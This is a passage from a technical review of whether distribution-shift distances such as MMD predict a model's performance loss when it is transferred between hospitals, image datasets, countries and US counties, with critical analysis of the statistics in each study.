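The 0.102 is the product of 0.177, the value for a one-input shift, and 0.577, the average similarity of two patients on the unchanged input. The first two moves have the same MMD because the Gaussian kernel weights the two inputs equally.

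A larger shift in the ignored input makes the mismatch worse. If the mean of X₂ rises by 3, MMD² reaches 0.518, five times the value for the shift in X₁, and the error is still 19.1%. Leaving X₂ out of the comparison would solve this problem but not help with the other rows.

The loss in this example jumps at −0.5 and 0.5, so the bound does not strictly apply. If the hospital overlooked that and assumed a norm of 1, the limit for each of the first two moves would be 0.32, the square root of 0.102. The error could then rise from 19.1% to as much as 51.1% at the target, which is worse than tossing a coin. In the last row the MMD is zero, so the same calculation would give an error of exactly 19.1%. The model actually misclassifies an additional 15.0% of patients, all with inputs that were common at the source and that it classified correctly there.

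### Transfer in opposite directions

The second and third rows describe the same pair of hospitals. MMD(P, Q) equals MMD(Q, P), but the error falls by 7.1 percentage points in one direction and rises by 7.1 in the other. For any fixed model, reversing the direction changes only the sign of the difference in error.

When each site trains its own model, the size of the error can also depend on the direction of transfer. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) gives an example with points on a circle. A line through the centre separates the two outcomes, and the learner knows only that the line is within 45 degrees of vertical. One site has points only in the top and bottom quarters of the circle, which the line must cross, and the other has points only in the left and right quarters. With enough data from the top and bottom, a model can locate the line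 exactly and make no errors on the left and right. A model trained on the left and right cannot locate the line, so even the best learner is wrong for 25% of points at the top and bottom on average. The Wasserstein distance between the sites is the same in both directions, as MMD must be.

In another of their examples, the more distant target is easier to predict. The source is one quarter of the circle, and the line can now point in any direction. Points on opposite sides of the centre always have opposite outcomes, so a model can transfer to the opposite quarter without error. On a neighbouring quarter, the best learner is wrong 12.5% of the time on average. Yet the opposite quarter is further from the source by the Wasserstein distance, and by MMD with a Gaussian kernel of any bandwidth.

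*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) finds the same asymmetry for models that classify by a single threshold. It also describes cases in which source data are more useful than target data, which can happen when more of the source data lie close to the boundary between the outcomes. For the hospital with the vendor's offer, a model trained on many borderline patients might therefore transfer better than one trained mostly on clear-cut cases, even if both sources have the same MMD from the hospital's data.

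### A lower average error can hide harm

A transfer can look successful by overall error even when the error rises for some patients. When the mean of X₁ rises by 1, the overall error falls from 19.1% to 12.1%. Suppose a positive outcome means death. The error then falls from 19.1% to 8.9% among patients predicted to die, but rises from 19.1% to 28.9% among those predicted to survive.

Patients with the same inputs have the same risk at the source and the target, but the mix of patients within each group differs. At the source, 38% of the patients with a negative X₁ are in the random band. At the target, negative values are less common and mostly close to zero, so 58% of these patients are in the band. Patients with a negative X₁ make up only 16% of the target's patients, so the lower error in the larger group outweighs their higher error in the average. A doctor who used the model to decide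 which patients could safely leave intensive care would find it less reliable at the target, even though its overall error had fallen by more than a third.

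## What did the test show across United States hospitals and regions?

Singh and colleagues measured the MMD between pairs of sites and the change in a mortality model's performance when it moved from one site to the other. The patients differed between every pair of sites, but the size of the difference did little to predict how much performance the model lost.

### Ten hospitals and four regions

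The eICU database covers 200,859 intensive-care stays at 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Singh and colleagues left out patients under 16, patients with burns, some transplant patients, readmissions during the same hospital stay, and patients who still had no recorded diagnosis after 24 hours. This left 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals.

Most of those hospitals were too small to train a model, so the researchers transferred models only between the ten largest. The smallest of the ten had 1,631 stays, so they used 1,631 from each to ensure that larger hospitals had no advantage. They also pooled the hospitals into four regions (Northeast, South, Midwest and West) and used 5,000 stays from each. They repeated everything on 100 random subsamples.

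The model was a logistic regression on the 14 inputs of SAPS II, a score doctors have used since 1993 to rate how ill a patient is. The inputs are age, whether the patient came for planned surgery, and 12 measurements such as temperature and urine output. The model used each measurement's worst value from the first 24 hours. The researchers filled in missing values with the average over the whole dataset, trained the model on 90% of the source's stays and held out the other 10%.

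The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of the results in brackets.

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the target | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
| Generalisation gap in AUC | −0.018 (−0.065 to 0.032) | −0.001 (−0.017 to 0.016) |
| Calibration slope at the target | 0.853 (0.725 to 0.983) | 0.968 (0.904 to 1.018) |
| Generalisation gap in slope | −0.074 (−0.279 to 0.121) | −0.008 (−0.081 to 0.075) |
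| MMD test at the 5% level | Rejected for every pair | Rejected for every pair |

The median loss in AUC between hospitals was small. For comparison, the AUC of SAPS II fell by 0.02 in its original study, from 0.88 on the training data to 0.86 in validation. The median loss was also about half the average of 0.037 in the review by Rockenschaub and colleagues. One likely reason is that all ten hospitals belonged to the same telehealth programme. Another is that Singh and colleagues used one fixed algorithm, whereas the review recorded the algorithm that performed best at the source in each study.

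Some hospitals were far from typical. Models trained at hospital 73, the largest, lost a median of 0.087 in AUC and 0.312 in calibration slope when tested at other hospitals. The AUC of models trained at hospital 252 improved when they were tested elsewhere.

### How much of the variation is chance?

The hospital models were trained on few deaths. Ninety per cent of 1,631 stays is 1,468, which would include between 57 and 137 deaths at the mortality rates usual in eICU. A model with 14 coefficients could overfit so few deaths, which would pull the calibration slope below 1 even if all hospitals were alike. The results are consistent with this. The median slope at the target is 0.147 below 1, and the median gap accounts for only 0.074 of that, so roughly half of the shortfall was probably present on the source's own held-out patients.

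The slope was much closer to 1 between regions. Singh and colleagues attribute the improvement to pooling hospitals, but the regional models also had three times as much training data. A comparison that pooled the hospitals but kept the training sets at 1,631 stays would separate the effect of pooling from the effect of more data.

The gaps in AUC are also noisy. If the held-out set was a tenth of 1,631 stays, it had 163 patients, of whom perhaps 6 to 15 died. With so few deaths, an AUC of about 0.8 has a standard error of 0.07 to 0.11. The quartiles of the gap between hospitals correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.07, so chance could account for most of the spread in the table.

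Averaging over 100 subsamples removes much, but not all, of this noise, because a hospital with only 1,631 stays contributes the same patients every time. With about 100 deaths among those patients, the hospital's AUC would still have a standard error of roughly 0.026, which is larger than the median gap.

### Missed deaths by racial group

Singh and colleagues also compared how often the models missed deaths among African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken as one group, and among everyone else. They counted a death as missed if the predicted risk was below the target's overall mortality rate. The share of deaths missed differed between the two groups by a median of 9.3 percentage points in transfers between hospitals and 4.0 points in transfers between regions. Which group had the larger share varied from transfer to transfer.

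These medians ignore the direction of the difference, so they would be above zero even if the models performed equally well for both groups. Suppose 6% of patients die, a fifth of those deaths are in the minority group, and the model misses a quarter of deaths in each group. With 1,631 patients, about 20 deaths would be in the minority group and 78 in the other, and chance alone would produce a median difference of about 7 percentage points. With 5,000 patients, it would produce about 4. The observed medians are only slightly higher than these chance values for hospitals and about the same for regions.

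The evidence for particular transfers is also uncertain. Models that moved from the Midwest to the West missed deaths in the minority group 6.4 points more often on average, but the 95% interval runs from −7.7 to 17.4. The researchers report a very small p-value for this average, probably because their test treats the 100 subsamples as independent even though they share patients. Hospital 338 had only 74 patients from the minority group, so with a mortality of 6%, its figure would depend on about four deaths.

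The researchers' practical advice does not depend on the true size of these differences. Changes in AUC and calibration slope did not correspond to the differences between groups, so a hospital could have a distance that predicted the AUC perfectly and still not know that the model performed poorly for one group of patients.

### A rejection for every pair

The MMD test rejected the hypothesis of equal distributions for all 45 pairs of hospitals and all six pairs of regions. This is not surprising, because with samples in the thousands a test can detect differences too small to matter. But a test that rejects every pair is useless for choosing between these sites. AUC rose by 0.032 or more in about a quarter of the hospital results and changed by less than 0.02 in at least half of the regional results, yet the test rejected for those moves as well as for the moves out of hospital 73.

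The size of MMD² could still have been informative, because it varied between pairs of hospitals. Hospital 73 stood out from the others, and models moved from it to the other nine hospitals performed much worse. Those nine moves alone don't show that MMD² predicts transfer, because MMD² is the same for the nine moves into hospital 73 and does not imply that those models also did badly.

Singh and colleagues plotted the gaps in AUC and calibration slope against MMD² and found "only low correlation". The main text of their article does not give the correlation coefficients.

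### Why a low correlation is hard to interpret

Ten hospitals give 90 transfers, counting each direction separately, but only 45 distances, because the distance between two hospitals is the same in both directions. Each distance therefore appears twice in the plot, with two different gaps. Any part of a gap that changes sign when the direction is reversed acts as noise, because the distance cannot predict it.

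That part may be large. Some hospitals have patients who are easier to rank, which raises the AUC of any model used there. The quartiles of the AUC at the target imply a standard deviation of about 0.04 between results, or 0.03 after subtracting the chance variation estimated above. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair of hospitals also has a loss due to the mismatch between them, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that MMD² predicts this loss perfectly. Moving a model from an easy hospital to a hard one would lower its AUC by the mismatch loss plus the difference in ease. In the opposite direction, the difference in ease would offset the loss.

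Under these assumptions, the correlation between MMD² and the gap in AUC would be only −0.43, and sampling error in the AUCs would weaken it to about −0.34. The study might therefore have found a low correlation even if MMD² measured mismatch perfectly.

The same data allow a fairer comparison. Each of the ten hospitals trained its own model, so the researchers could subtract the local model's AUC from the imported model's AUC at the same hospital. Both models would be tested on the same patients, so differences between hospitals in how easy patients are to rank would cancel out. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend using the local model's performance as the ceiling in this way. A strong correlation between the AUC difference and MMD² would then mean that MMD² tracks how much AUC a hospital loses by using another hospital's model. The hospital with the vendor's offer still could not predict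 the imported model's AUC from MMD² alone, because that AUC also depends on how easy its own patients are to rank.

The 90 points are also not independent, so they contain less information than 90 independent points would. Hospital 73 is the source or target in 18 of them, so one unusual hospital can create or hide a correlation. All nine gaps for a given source are calculated by subtracting the same AUC on held-out patients, so if that AUC was high by luck, all nine transfers look like losses. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation would need a magnitude above 0.21 with 90 independent points, or above 0.63 with ten. The strength of the evidence here is somewhere between those two cases.

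A permutation test can account for the shared hospitals. It keeps the table of gaps fixed, shuffles the hospitals' names in the table of distances, and recalculates the correlation after each shuffle.

The low correlation comes from one choice of kernel and one way of scaling the inputs, and a different choice might have ranked the pairs of hospitals differently. It is thus poor evidence that MMD can never predict a loss. But it is the study's only direct evidence on the question, and it gives a hospital no reason to rely on MMD.

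### Did the comparison include deaths?

It is unclear whether Singh and colleagues compared only the inputs or also the outcome. In the caption for the test results, they refer to a change in the distribution of features, but in the text they link hospital 73's large distance to its low mortality.

If death was among the variables tested, the null hypothesis was that the joint distribution is the same, Q(X, Y) = P(X, Y), and a rejection could reflect covariate shift, label shift or conditional shift. A hospital without outcome data could not run this version of the test.

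It probably affects the numbers much less. Suppose the researchers standardised 14 inputs and the outcome and applied one Gaussian kernel with the usual bandwidth. If mortality were 3.9% at one hospital and 9.3% at the other, the outcome would add about 0.0009 to MMD², as much as a difference of less than four years in mean age. Under those settings, low mortality alone would hardly make hospital 73 stand out, and most of its distance would have to come from the inputs.

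### What the causal graph added

MMD² is a single number, so it does not identify which variables differ. To find them, Singh and colleagues used the Fast Causal Inference algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables are independent once certain other variables are held fixed. The researchers included the hospital as a variable, so a remaining arrow from hospital to temperature, for example, means that the other recorded variables do not fully explain why temperatures differ between hospitals.

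All 14 inputs and the outcome varied with the hospital, but only age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory values did so directly. The rest changed because these had changed. A hospital's region, number of beds and teaching status explained only part of the variation. A data team at the target hospital could use the list of directly affected variables to decide what to investigate first. If urine output is on the list, for instance, the team could ask whether nurses at the two hospitals record it in the same way.

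The graph also linked race directly to nine of the inputs: planned surgery, four vital signs and four laboratory values. Four of those nine also varied with the hospital. Singh and colleagues infer that the relation between inputs and death learned at one hospital will not hold at another, which would be conditional shift.

These links do not justify that inference. They show that the inputs typical of each racial group differ between hospitals, but patients with the same 14 inputs could still have the same risk everywhere. A direct arrow from hospital to death would be better evidence of conditional shift, but the researchers describe direct effects only on patient characteristics. The absence of such an arrow would not rule out conditional shift, because deaths are rare and the algorithm may lack the power to detect a modest difference in risk. The researchers describe the graph as a compact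 summary of which variables are independent of each other, and they do not use it to estimate the effects of treatment.

Clinical practice is a plausible source of conditional shift. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) divides the causes of failed transfer into those the experimenter controls and those inherent in how clinical data arise, with special attention to site-specific practices. Both kinds may have affected the eICU results, since the experimenter chose to train on fewer than 150 deaths but did not control how each hospital ordered tests and treated patients.

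### The limits of one telehealth programme

The main limitation Singh and colleagues name is that all the intensive-care units belonged to one programme run by a single provider. Hospitals that joined it may resemble each other more than a vendor's hospitals resemble a small rural one. That would narrow the range of distances, which tends to weaken a correlation, so the result might not hold among hospitals that differ more. The ten largest hospitals are also a poor guide to the small ones most likely to buy a model off the shelf.

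The model had only 14 inputs, chosen by experts decades ago. A network with hundreds of inputs has more chances to rely on local habits, such as which tests doctors order at night, and might lose more performance when used elsewhere. The database does not record staffing, budgets or the wealth of the surrounding area, so the causal graph could not include them. The study also did not examine change over time, because the records cover only two calendar years.

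Singh and colleagues treat the weak correlation as a reason to develop better measures of shift. They point to an earlier approach by Debray and colleagues that trains a model to distinguish source patients from target patients. This approach explained performance at new sites well when those sites differed mainly in their mix of patients.

### Later hospital studies

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of this comparison with more hospitals. The closest studies address different questions. *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Critical Care* (2022) also uses eICU, but it identifies unusual hospitals by how well models perform there. This method requires outcome data and cannot show whether a distance would have predicted that performance.

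The Toronto study by Subasri and colleagues compared model outputs instead of inputs, and its results are more favourable to MMD. The test detected a difference in only some comparisons, and models lost some performance in those. But the study moved models in only two directions, from academic to community hospitals and the reverse, which is too few to establish whether a larger distance goes with a larger loss. The two studies' results could differ because this one compared outputs, because the hospitals were different, or by chance.

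*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) cites a preprint by Yamamoto, Wu and colleagues (2026) on predicting deaths from sepsis in eICU and MIMIC-IV, a recent version of the MIMIC database. The preprint reports an association between larger shifts and features that reflect how staff monitor a patient rather than the patient's physiology.

This may also affect the results of Singh and colleagues. If they calculated MMD² after filling missing values with averages, part of the distance between two hospitals could reflect how often doctors order tests. If the model gives those tests little weight, this difference might increase the distance without adding much to the loss.

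A more informative repeat would need more hospitals, but only ten in eICU had as many as 1,631 stays. Fifty hospitals would provide 1,225 distances instead of 45. But if each contributed 500 stays, at 6% mortality there would be only about 30 deaths per hospital, and the standard error of an AUC would be close to 0.05. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by training one model on a large separate source and testing it at all fifty hospitals. That would reduce the number of distances to fifty, but it is the comparison the hospital with the vendor's offer needs, because that hospital is considering one model from one source.

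## Does a larger distance predict a larger loss on benchmarks and between countries?

Ten hospitals are too few to settle whether a larger distance goes with a larger loss, and the small number of deaths made each measured loss uncertain. Image collections avoid both problems because researchers can test one network on dozens of altered collections, each with thousands of labelled images. Recent studies have run similar tests on photographs from dozens of countries and commuting records from thousands of counties. In most of this work, larger distances went with larger losses, whereas Singh and colleagues found only a low correlation between distance and loss across hospitals. But the relation was sometimes weak, and one fitted to one kind of shift did not always hold for another.

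### Predicting the accuracy of image classifiers

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tried to predict a network's accuracy on new images without using the images' labels. They used 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks are old, so their accuracies are out of date, but the experiment still directly tests whether MMD predicts a loss in accuracy.

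The researchers used two kinds of shift. *Synthetic* shifts are corruptions that a program applies to existing photographs, such as noise, fog or blur, at five intensities. *Natural* shifts come from the way people collected the images. The six natural test sets were three versions of a new collection that closely imitated ImageNet, a set of video frames, a set of sketches and a set of artistic renditions. The procedure had three steps:

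1. For each network, measure the distance between the original and the corrupted images for 11 types of corruption, along with the loss of accuracy.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the loss from the distance.
3. Use the line to predict the loss on eight other types of corruption and on the natural test sets.

The distances compared features from each network's penultimate layer. MMD used the kernel k(x, x′) = x · x′, which reduces it to the length of the difference between the average source and target features. This kernel is not characteristic, and MMD with this kernel can detect only differences in averages. The *Fréchet distance* also compares the features' variances and correlations. Guillory and colleagues also tried a classifier that separates source images from target images, and the *difference of confidences*, which is the network's average top probability on source images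 minus its average on target images.

The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points.

| Predictor | New types of corruption | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss | 32.8 | 23.4 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Source–target classifier (AUC) | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 |

MMD predicted the loss of accuracy well on new types of corruption. On natural shifts the networks lost less accuracy, but MMD's prediction error doubled, so a line fitted to noise and fog predicted the loss on sketches poorly. The classifier's predictions on natural shifts were hardly better than assuming no loss. Its AUC cannot exceed 1, and it can probably get close to 1 whenever two collections have visibly different styles, whether or not the difference harms the network.

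A baseline that assumes no loss is easy to beat, because corruptions lower accuracy and any line that reflects this will do better. A stricter baseline would always predict the average loss, as in the X-ray study by Badea and colleagues.

Predictions from MMD were off by 74 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard for an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy fell by about 87 points, but the predicted loss was roughly 13. Predictions from the difference of confidences were off by 39 points, which is also too much to be useful.

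The Fréchet distance had smaller errors than either the difference of confidences or MMD when Guillory and colleagues fitted the lines to natural shifts and predicted the losses on the two groups of corruptions. It was off by 5.6 and 4.5 points, the difference of confidences by 7.0 and 9.6, and MMD by 8.3 and 6.0.

The researchers fitted a separate line for each network. When they plotted MMD against the loss for all 12 networks together, there was little visible relation, but the correlation was much stronger for a single network. One reason is that each network's features have their own scale. Doubling all of a network's features and halving the last layer's weights on them would leave every prediction the same but double this version of MMD. A hospital choosing between two vendors' models therefore cannot compare MMDs that were each computed on a different model's features.

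### A good ranking can still give poor predictions

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, argue that distance is not a reliable substitute for measured accuracy. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on corrupted versions. Between two of these test sets, MMD rose from 87.63 to 88.35, or by less than 1%, while accuracy fell from 66.53% to 47.73%. In a similar example, the Fréchet distance rose from 223.36 to 224.04 and accuracy fell from 61.06% to 46.99%. (With a Gaussian kernel MMD cannot exceed 1.41, so the researchers must have used another kernel or another scale.)

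These examples are weaker evidence than they appear. The comparison covers 14 types of corruption, which at five intensities would make 70 test sets and 2,415 pairs. With that many pairs, some will have nearly equal distances and very different accuracies even if distance predicts accuracy well overall.

The Fréchet distance was a good guide to the order of the test sets by error rate. For the same type of network, its rank correlation with the error rate was 0.964, and a straight line explained about 86% of the variation in error (R² = 0.858). If the error rates had a standard deviation of 15 points across test sets, predictions from the line would typically miss by about 6 points, and two test sets at the same distance would differ in accuracy by 14 points or more about one time in 13. The example with the Fréchet distance is therefore what one would expect from a strong but imperfect relation.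 Xie and colleagues do not report these correlations for MMD.

A rank correlation depends only on order, so it can be close to 1 even when the predicted sizes are often wrong. In this experiment, the distance-based predictions were least accurate where the error was high, which is where a correct warning would be most useful.

The design also helped produce the high rank correlation, because each corruption comes in five intensities, and a stronger blur or more noise usually increases both the distance and the error. TRACE's synthetic tests had the same advantage. Hospitals do not differ from a source by increasing amounts of one corruption, so their distances are less likely to rank them correctly by error.

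### Coloured digits

*Colored MNIST* is a collection of handwritten digits in red or green, in which the colour is correlated with the label. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) used it to test whether several distances respond to a change in that correlation. When they raised the correlation from 0.1 at the source to 0.9 at the target, MMD was 0.01, compared with 0.00 when nothing changed. When they instead added a new colour, blue, to the target images, MMD was 1.00.

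The first change can make a model less accurate than guessing. A network that has learned to associate red with one class will misclassify most red digits when most of them belong to the other. In the researchers' benchmark on this task, the relation between colour and label flips between the training and test images. Standard training reached 29.9% accuracy, while guessing between the two classes would give 50%.

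Ye and colleagues assume that one fixed rule assigns the labels at both sites, and that the label depends on the digit's shape and not its colour. The inputs include the shape, so P(Y | X) stays the same. The change is in how often particular shapes and colours occur together, which makes this a covariate shift. If P(Y | X) had changed instead, MMD on the inputs could not have detected it.

A simplified version shows why MMD can be so small. Suppose that half of the digits at each site are low and half are high, and that half are red and half are green. At the source, 10% of the low digits and 90% of the high digits are red. At the target, these percentages are swapped. A kernel that equals 1 when two images match in both colour and class, and 0 otherwise, gives an MMD² of 0.64, which is a large difference. But a kernel on pixels compares images without their class labels. Two 3s in different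 handwriting can differ in as many pixels as a 3 and an 8, so the similarity of two images depends mainly on their colour and the exact position of the strokes. Taken separately, colours and strokes have the same distribution at both sites, so the MMD can be small.

Hospitals could differ in the same way. Suppose the source hospital uses a portable X-ray machine mainly for patients too ill to leave their beds, while the target uses one mainly for routine checks. If both take the same share of X-rays with the portable machine and pneumonia is equally common at both, MMD could be close to zero. A model that treats the look of a portable X-ray as a sign of pneumonia would still do badly at the target.

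Ye and colleagues propose two measures in place of one distance. *Diversity shift* covers features that occur at only one of the sites, such as the blue digits. *Correlation shift* covers features that occur at both sites but relate differently to the label at each. On the coloured digits, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67 when the target's correlation was 0.9, and it fell steadily to zero as that correlation approached the source's. They also found a noticeable correlation shift between ImageNet and its close imitation, although people can hardly tell the two apart.

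Estimating correlation shift requires labels from both sites, so a hospital without outcome labels cannot estimate it. The researchers also warn that the size of either shift does not measure how hard a transfer will be.

### Photographs and satellite images from different countries

A study of real differences between places appeared in April 2026. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, compared images from different countries with a distance they call GeoSpOT. It uses optimal transport, the method behind the Wasserstein distance, and not MMD. The computation matches the images of one country with those of another as cheaply as possible, and the distance is the average cost of the matches. The cost of matching two images is a weighted sum:

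cost = λ × (difference in features) + (1 − λ) × (difference in location)

The features come from a pretrained network. For location, the researchers tried the *geodesic distance*, the distance over the Earth's surface, and the difference between *location embeddings*. A location embedding is a list of numbers that a network called a location encoder computes from a latitude and longitude. The GeoCLIP encoder learned to match coordinates with photographs taken there, so two places on different continents can have similar embeddings if they look alike.

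In practice, the computation smooths the matching slightly, then subtracts half of each country's distance from itself. Suppose the smoothing were very heavy, the location term were dropped, and each image's features were scaled to length 1. The result would then be half the squared MMD between the two countries' features, with the same simple kernel that Guillory and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues used light smoothing, so their results may not hold for MMD.

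They trained a model in each country and measured each transfer by the relative change in accuracy:

Δ = (accuracy of the source's model − accuracy of the target's own model) / accuracy of the target's own model × 100%

Both models are tested on the same images from the target. If the imported model is right 45% of the time and the local model 60%, the relative change is −25%. The hospital study by Singh and colleagues did not include this comparison with a local model.

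The data came from three collections. Geo-YFCC has photographs and captions from Flickr, in 1,261 categories and from 62 countries. FMoW-Wilds has satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, and the researchers used images from 25 countries. GeoDE has photographs of 40 kinds of common object that contributors took for the collection, and the researchers used photographs from 19 countries. In every case a larger distance went with a larger loss. The table shows how strong the rank correlation was.

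| Distance based on | Flickr photographs | Flickr captions | Satellite images | GeoDE photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image or text features | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| GeoCLIP location embeddings | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Both, equally weighted | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Geodesic distance | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Location embeddings, which require only coordinates, did about as well as image features on photographs and clearly better on satellite images, where they were the best predictor. The researchers suggest that GeoCLIP captures human and environmental patterns that also affect how well models transfer. The image features came from a network trained on ordinary photographs, so they may not suit satellite images well. Physical distance alone was a weak predictor in every case.

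The correlations may be lower on GeoDE because its images are spread evenly over the 40 kinds of object, whereas people choose what to upload to Flickr. One country's Flickr photographs may include many ski slopes and another's many beaches. That difference would increase the distance between the two sets of images and lower the accuracy of a model that had seen few beaches. Part of the correlation of 0.74 could therefore come from differences in how often each category occurs, which is closer to label shift than to a change in how things look.

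The distances were less useful for predicting the size of a loss. With features and location combined, R² was 0.56 for Flickr photographs, 0.29 for satellite images and 0.15 for GeoDE. For Flickr, the typical prediction error is therefore two-thirds of what it would be if one always predicted the average loss, and for GeoDE it is 92%.

Two choices in the method may have affected these figures. Zhang and colleagues divided all costs for each pair of countries by the largest cost in that pair, so each pair has its own scale, just as it does in MMD when the median bandwidth is recalculated for each pair. They also trained on a fixed share of each country's images, so countries with more images had larger training sets. A country with few images probably has a weak local model, which makes an imported model look good by comparison, whatever the distance.

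### Choosing which countries to train on

If distances rank sources correctly, someone with no labelled data at the target can use them to decide where to get training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this with China, Brazil and the United States as targets. For each target, they started with the closest country, then repeatedly added whichever country brought the pooled data closest to the target, until they had selected one, two or five countries. They then trained on 2,000 images drawn equally from the selected countries.

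On Flickr photographs, choosing countries by any version of the distance beat choosing them at random for all three targets. *Global training*, which draws the same number of images (2,000) from all the other countries together, is a harder standard. For China, the best version of the distance beat global training with two or five countries, but not with one. Using more countries helped for China, made little difference for Brazil and lowered accuracy for the United States.

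When the search used location embeddings for Brazil, it chose France and Portugal as well as Argentina and Colombia, rather than only the nearest neighbours. A group of countries that are each further from the target can together resemble it better than a group that are all close to it in the same way.

This is good evidence that choosing sources by distance works better than choosing them at random. It is weaker evidence against global training, because the best combination of distance and number of countries varied with the target. Someone without labels from the target would not know which combination to use, while global training requires no such choice. There were also only three targets.

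### Commuting flows between American counties

Predictions about people may not transfer as simply as predictions about images, where an object keeps the same label wherever the image comes from. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility*, studied models that estimate how many people commute between each pair of neighbourhoods in a county. The inputs include 97 demographic variables and the numbers of 36 kinds of place, such as shops. They used data from 2,265 counties, training a separate model on each of 48 states and testing it on counties in the other states.

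The main performance measure is the overlap between predicted and actual flows, which ranges from 0 to 1. If 30 people commute on one route and 10 on another, and the model predicts 20 on each, the overlap is 2 × (20 + 10) / (40 + 40) = 0.75. The main model, a neural network called DeepGravity, had an average overlap of 0.603 in states other than the one it was trained on.

The study mentions MMD but uses two other measures of shift. The *mutual information shift* measures how well each input alone distinguishes source neighbourhoods from target ones, averaged over the inputs. It is zero if every input has the same distribution in both places. Because it takes one input at a time, it would miss a change in how inputs occur together. Unless the calculation gives both places equal weight, the score also depends on the ratio of neighbourhoods between them. If the two places had no input values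 in common, the score would be 0.69 with equal numbers of neighbourhoods, but only 0.06 if the state had 1,000 and the county 10.

The second measure, the *Moran shift*, is the target's *Moran's I* minus the source's. Moran's I is higher when neighbouring areas have similar characteristics. Unlike MMD, the Moran shift changes sign when the source and target are swapped.

Zhou and colleagues related these measures to performance using a regression with a separate constant for each source state and an adjustment for each target county. The overlap was lower when the mutual information shift was larger, and higher when the Moran shift was larger. Each association had the same direction in all four types of model, with p-values below 0.001.

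The p-values are not very informative, because testing each county with the models of 47 other states gives over 100,000 results. The association for DeepGravity was very small, with a coefficient for mutual information shift of −0.023 on the log-odds scale. If the coefficient is per unit of shift, going from the smallest to the largest typical shift, 0.14, would lower an overlap of 0.60 by less than 0.001. If it is per standard deviation, a rise of one standard deviation would lower that overlap by about 0.006. By comparison, the average overlap ranged from about 0.58 to 0.65 depending on which state supplied the training data.

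The size of the association also depended on the model. The coefficient for boosted decision trees was −0.430, about 19 times as large as for DeepGravity. So a line fitted for one model would be badly wrong for another, even with the same places and measure of shift.

The result for the Moran shift probably depends on the target and only a little on how it differs from the source. The regression has a constant for each source state, which absorbs everything fixed about that state, including its Moran's I, so only the target's value is left to explain the results. The coefficient therefore means that commuting is easier to predict in counties where neighbouring areas are alike, wherever the model was trained.

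The evidence was weaker when the results were averaged for each source state. The mutual information shift was associated with the overlap (p = 0.018) but not with the average size of the errors (p = 0.152), while the Moran shift was associated with the size of the errors but not with the overlap. Neither association would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six tests (three variables and two measures of performance). The number of neighbourhoods in the training data had no significant association with performance, but with 48 states the analysis could easily miss a modest one.

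The overlap for a pair of states often depended on the direction of transfer, differing by up to 0.2. Models trained in Arizona, California, Florida, New Jersey and four other states generally transferred worse than models from other states. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to differences in geographic structure. Some of the variation must reflect how easy each target is, because they did not compare the imported models with local ones. The average overlap exceeded 0.70 in parts of the Midwest but was only 0.33 to 0.48 in some coastal areas.

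### From a correlation to a choice between offers

A hospital offered models by several vendors could compare its patients with those of each vendor's source hospitals and prefer the model with the smallest distance. A rank correlation between distance and loss can be converted into the probability that, of two randomly chosen transfers, the one with the smaller distance also has the smaller loss. The calculation below assumes that distance and loss follow a joint normal distribution once each is on a suitable scale.

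| Transfers and distance | Rank correlation | Chance that the closer transfer loses less |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Fréchet distance | 0.96 | 92% |
| Flickr photographs, features and location | 0.74 | 77% |
| Satellite images, location embeddings | 0.65 | 73% |
| GeoDE photographs, features and location | 0.38 | 63% |
| GeoDE photographs, geodesic distance | 0.17 | 56% |

Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time. The figures for countries mix transfers with different sources and different targets, so they may be too high or too low for a hospital comparing several sources for one target. Vendors' models also differ in more than their training data, so a better model from a more distant source could easily be the right choice.

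The correlation also depends on how widely the distances vary, and Flickr photographs from 62 countries vary far more than patients in American intensive-care units. An R² of 0.56 corresponds to a correlation of 0.75. If the relation stayed the same but the distances had half the spread, the correlation would fall to about 0.49, and with a quarter of the spread, to 0.27. The low correlation between hospitals in a single telehealth programme is therefore compatible with a much stronger one across a more varied group.

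Even over a wide range of distances, though, distance may predict loss less well between hospitals than on image benchmarks. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but moving between hospitals can also change how labels relate to inputs (conditional shift), and the resulting loss need not be related to the distance between inputs.

A hospital that has been offered only one model needs to know the size of the loss, not a ranking. A distance can predict that size only if the vendor has already tested the same model at enough other hospitals to fit a line. If the AUC falls by 0.037 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between hospitals, a hospital that doesn't know its distance could expect, with 95% probability, anything from a loss of 0.135 to a gain of 0.061. If the distance predicted as well as the best one does for Flickr photographs, a hospital at the average distance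 could narrow this range to between a loss of 0.102 and a gain of 0.028. If it predicted as poorly as it does for GeoDE, the range would be almost as wide as before.

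## How much of the loss disappears when the difference in inputs is corrected?

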